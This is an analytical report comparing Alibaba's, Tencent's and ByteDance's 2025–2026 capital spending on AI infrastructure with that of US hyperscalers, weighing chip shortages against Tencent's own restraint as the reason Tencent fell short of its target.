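Alibaba's capex was 12.2% of its revenue in calendar 2025. Its financial year ends in March, so calendar-year revenue has to be added up from shorter periods. Revenue was RMB 996,347 million in the financial year to March 2025, of which RMB 759,893 million came in the first nine months, leaving RMB 236,454 million for January to March. Adding RMB 495,447 million for April to September and RMB 284,843 million for October to December gives RMB 1,016,744 million for 2025.

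Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its row also adds up quarters to give calendar-year totals. Its capex for financial year 2025 was $88.2 billion, about $30 billion less than for calendar 2025. Using the financial year would miss much of the acceleration in spending in the second half of 2025.

### Differences in what the companies count

Tencent's capex total is the spending it recorded, while Alibaba's is the cash it paid. Tencent's capex payments were RMB 88.3 billion in 2025, 22% more than in 2024. On a cash basis, Alibaba therefore outspent Tencent by 40%, not 56%, and Tencent's growth looks stronger, though still far below Alibaba's 71%.

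Finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, add a lot to Microsoft's capex figure. Without them, its capex in 2025 was about $83 billion, or 27% of revenue. Meta's figure includes its much smaller repayments on such leases, while Tencent's excludes leases.

Amazon's total covers warehouses and delivery equipment as well as data centres, minus what Amazon received from property sales and incentives. Alibaba's capex includes land and office campuses, but these were probably a small part of it. Its chief financial officer said Alibaba had spent about RMB 120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, when total capex was RMB 126.6 billion.

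ByteDance publishes no accounts. The table's figure for its 2025 spending on AI infrastructure, about RMB 150 billion, comes from SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), which cites a Financial Times report based on two people familiar with the company's plans. If the figure excludes offices and other buildings, ByteDance's total capex was higher.

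Comparing capex as a share of revenue can also mislead, because Alibaba and Amazon sell goods directly, which brings in a lot of revenue at low margins and makes their capex look small. Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, so Meta is probably a closer match. Meta's capex was more than three times as large a share of its revenue as Tencent's.

Comparing capex with operating profit better shows how much of a burden the spending was for each Chinese company. Tencent's capex in 2025 was about a third of its operating profit of RMB 241.6 billion, while Alibaba's was more than one and a half times its operating profit of RMB 79.5 billion.

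### How the Chinese rivals framed their plans

On Alibaba's results call in February 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu outlined a plan to invest aggressively in AI and cloud infrastructure over the next three years (TechNode, 2025). Alibaba then committed at least RMB 380 billion to the plan, more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years.

Alibaba's three-year plan works out at about RMB 127 billion a year, close to what the company spent in 2025. But the plan set no annual targets, which made progress hard to judge. Capex fell by 23% in the first quarter of 2025, and Dao Insights gave this as the main reason Alibaba's US shares fell by more than 8% the day after the results. Spending at that quarter's rate would have totalled only RMB 295 billion over three years. Capex rose by 57% in the next quarter.

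Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba would add to the original sum. By November 2026 he was saying that new computing rules around the world would affect Alibaba's data centre plans, and that the company might lower both its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

ByteDance's plans are known only from annual budgets that unnamed sources have described to reporters. As of December 2025, its preliminary budget for 2026 was RMB 160 billion, only 7% more than it had reportedly spent in 2025. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* reports that RMB 85 billion of this was for AI processors.

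Reports disagree about that part of the budget. The American Bazaar, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that ByteDance spent RMB 85 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend about RMB 100 billion in 2026 if it could buy Nvidia's H200. If the 2025 figure is right, ByteDance spent more on Nvidia chips alone than Tencent recorded for all its capex. That would be strong evidence against Tencent's explanation, but the figure is hard to rely on because the reports conflict.

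Tencent set a one-year target of spending a "low teens" percentage of its revenue, a smaller commitment than Alibaba's plan. The target also tied Tencent's AI spending to the size of its existing business, while Alibaba planned to invest ahead of the revenue it expected. Alibaba nevertheless ended 2025 with spending at 12.2% of revenue, within the target range that Tencent missed.

### What rivals' spending says about the shortfall

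Judging by the amounts alone, the chip rules do not appear to have forced Tencent to stop at RMB 79 billion, since Alibaba and ByteDance both spent much more under the same rules. ByteDance's lead over Tencent appears to be new, because Omdia estimated that the two companies bought about the same number of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024.

The timing is kinder to Tencent. Alibaba's spending also fell in the second half of 2025, as the two companies' cash payments show:

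| Capex payments (RMB billion) | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 31.8 | 39.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 38.7 | 22.9 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 29.0 | 22.4 |

Between the first and second halves of 2025, Alibaba's payments fell by 4% and Tencent's by 8%. Tencent's recorded capex fell by 30%, but Alibaba gives no equivalent figure. Because payments lag behind deliveries, Alibaba's new purchases could have fallen by a similar amount without the drop showing in its payments.

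In the fourth quarter, Alibaba's capex payments were 9% lower than a year earlier, despite its three-year plan and fast-growing demand for its cloud services. The drop is consistent with a shortage that affected both Alibaba and Tencent. It could also reflect ordinary swings in purchasing, which Alibaba has cited to explain changes in its capex.

ByteDance provides more direct evidence that chip supply limited spending. EqualOcean's sources said that ByteDance's 2026 capex could increase significantly if it could buy H200 chips without restrictions. At the time, it planned only a test order of 20,000 chips at around $20,000 each, for a total of about $400 million, or less than 2% of its preliminary budget. ByteDance's budget depended on access to a chip, which put it in much the same position that Tencent described for itself in 2025.

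Alibaba and ByteDance also had ways around the shortage that Tencent lacked or used less. Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, T-Head, had begun producing its own GPU at scale, and Alibaba said in March 2026 that the chip contributed meaningfully to the supply for its cloud. ByteDance was spending billions of dollars to lease data centres abroad. Its chip design unit of about 1,000 people had also made progress on a processor meant to match Nvidia's H20 at a lower cost, though a chip at that stage could not have supplied much capacity in 2025.

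Tencent also had a Chinese supplier, Enflame, but evidently could not get enough chips to keep to its plan. A company with its own chip could keep spending when Nvidia's were unavailable, which makes Tencent's account more believable. But the shortage was also partly a result of Tencent's earlier choices, because export controls applied to all three companies and Alibaba had invested enough in an alternative to make a difference.

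#### The case that Tencent chose restraint

KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* argues that Tencent and Alibaba had different reasons to invest. According to Omdia, Alibaba had 35.8% of China's cloud market in the first half of 2025, ahead of ByteDance's Volcano Engine at 14.8% and Huawei at 13.1%. As the market leader, Alibaba could rent new chips to its existing customers. Its cloud revenue grew by 18% in the first quarter of 2025 and 36% in the fourth, so it had good reason to keep adding capacity.

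Alibaba was also under more pressure than Tencent. Its share of Chinese online shopping fell from nearly 85% in 2015 to below 40% in 2024, and KrASIA describes AI as Alibaba's next source of growth. WeChat protected Tencent's main businesses, so the company was less willing to take on the fixed costs of AI infrastructure.

Alibaba's free cash flow, by its own definition, was about minus RMB 26 billion in 2025. The main cause was its spending on rapid delivery of food and other goods, but it kept building data centres, which shows that a Chinese company might accept a cash outflow to keep investing. Tencent generated RMB 92.5 billion of free cash flow in the second half of 2025 alone.

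KrASIA groups ByteDance with Tencent among the more restrained spenders, but ByteDance reportedly spent more than Alibaba in 2025 with less than half of Alibaba's share of the cloud market. A company evidently did not need a dominant cloud business to want a lot of chips. ByteDance, like Tencent, has large advertising and video businesses that can use them.

Tencent's position in the cloud market, its reliance on WeChat and its general caution explain why it set a modest target better than they explain why it missed that target. Despite these factors, Tencent also spent more than Alibaba from April to September 2026, when it recorded RMB 134 billion of capex and paid RMB 124 billion, against Alibaba's RMB 118 billion.

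The most plausible explanation is that a chip shortage held back all three companies, and that Tencent cut its spending more readily because it had less need to overcome the shortage. The rivals' behaviour does not show how much of the shortfall came from each cause. Working that out would require knowing what chips each company was offered, at what price, and which it turned down.

The US hyperscalers' capex grew by 56% to 84% in 2025, so Tencent's 3% growth was not typical of companies building AI. But the US companies had better access to chips and larger cloud or advertising businesses, and either advantage could explain the difference.

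### Spending and plans in 2026

The US companies began 2026 planning another large increase in capital spending. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $150 billion.

*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Rhodium Group, a US research firm, that AI infrastructure capex at 13 listed Chinese companies would rise 103% in 2026 to RMB 932 billion ($139 billion). Rhodium estimated that China's AI build-out was only 15% to 20% of the US level, and that revenue from the companies' AI labs would cover less than 8% of the year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expected financing to matter more than chips in the long run.

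ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending budget to more than RMB 200 billion, at least 25% above the preliminary figure, partly because memory prices rose. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that the company was giving a larger share of the budget to Chinese chips. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* also lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, which could add capacity outside China.

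Alibaba's capex was RMB 67.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than Tencent's RMB 52.8 billion. 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) estimated that ByteDance was spending at least on Tencent's scale, while Baidu and other large Chinese internet companies spent only RMB 6 billion to RMB 8 billion each. In the third quarter, Tencent's capex rose to RMB 81.4 billion, while Alibaba's fell to RMB 50.5 billion, still 60% more than a year earlier. Alibaba's free cash flow that quarter was minus RMB 34.5 billion.

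Alibaba still expected to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, even if it lowered the overall plan. It hoped to return to positive cash flow in the second half of 2028, as supplies of T-Head's chips grew. Tencent expected its spending to stay near its 2026 peak through 2027.

The US restrictions of November 2026 on renting chips abroad led Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to begin moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget. Executives and analysts warned that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of new models.
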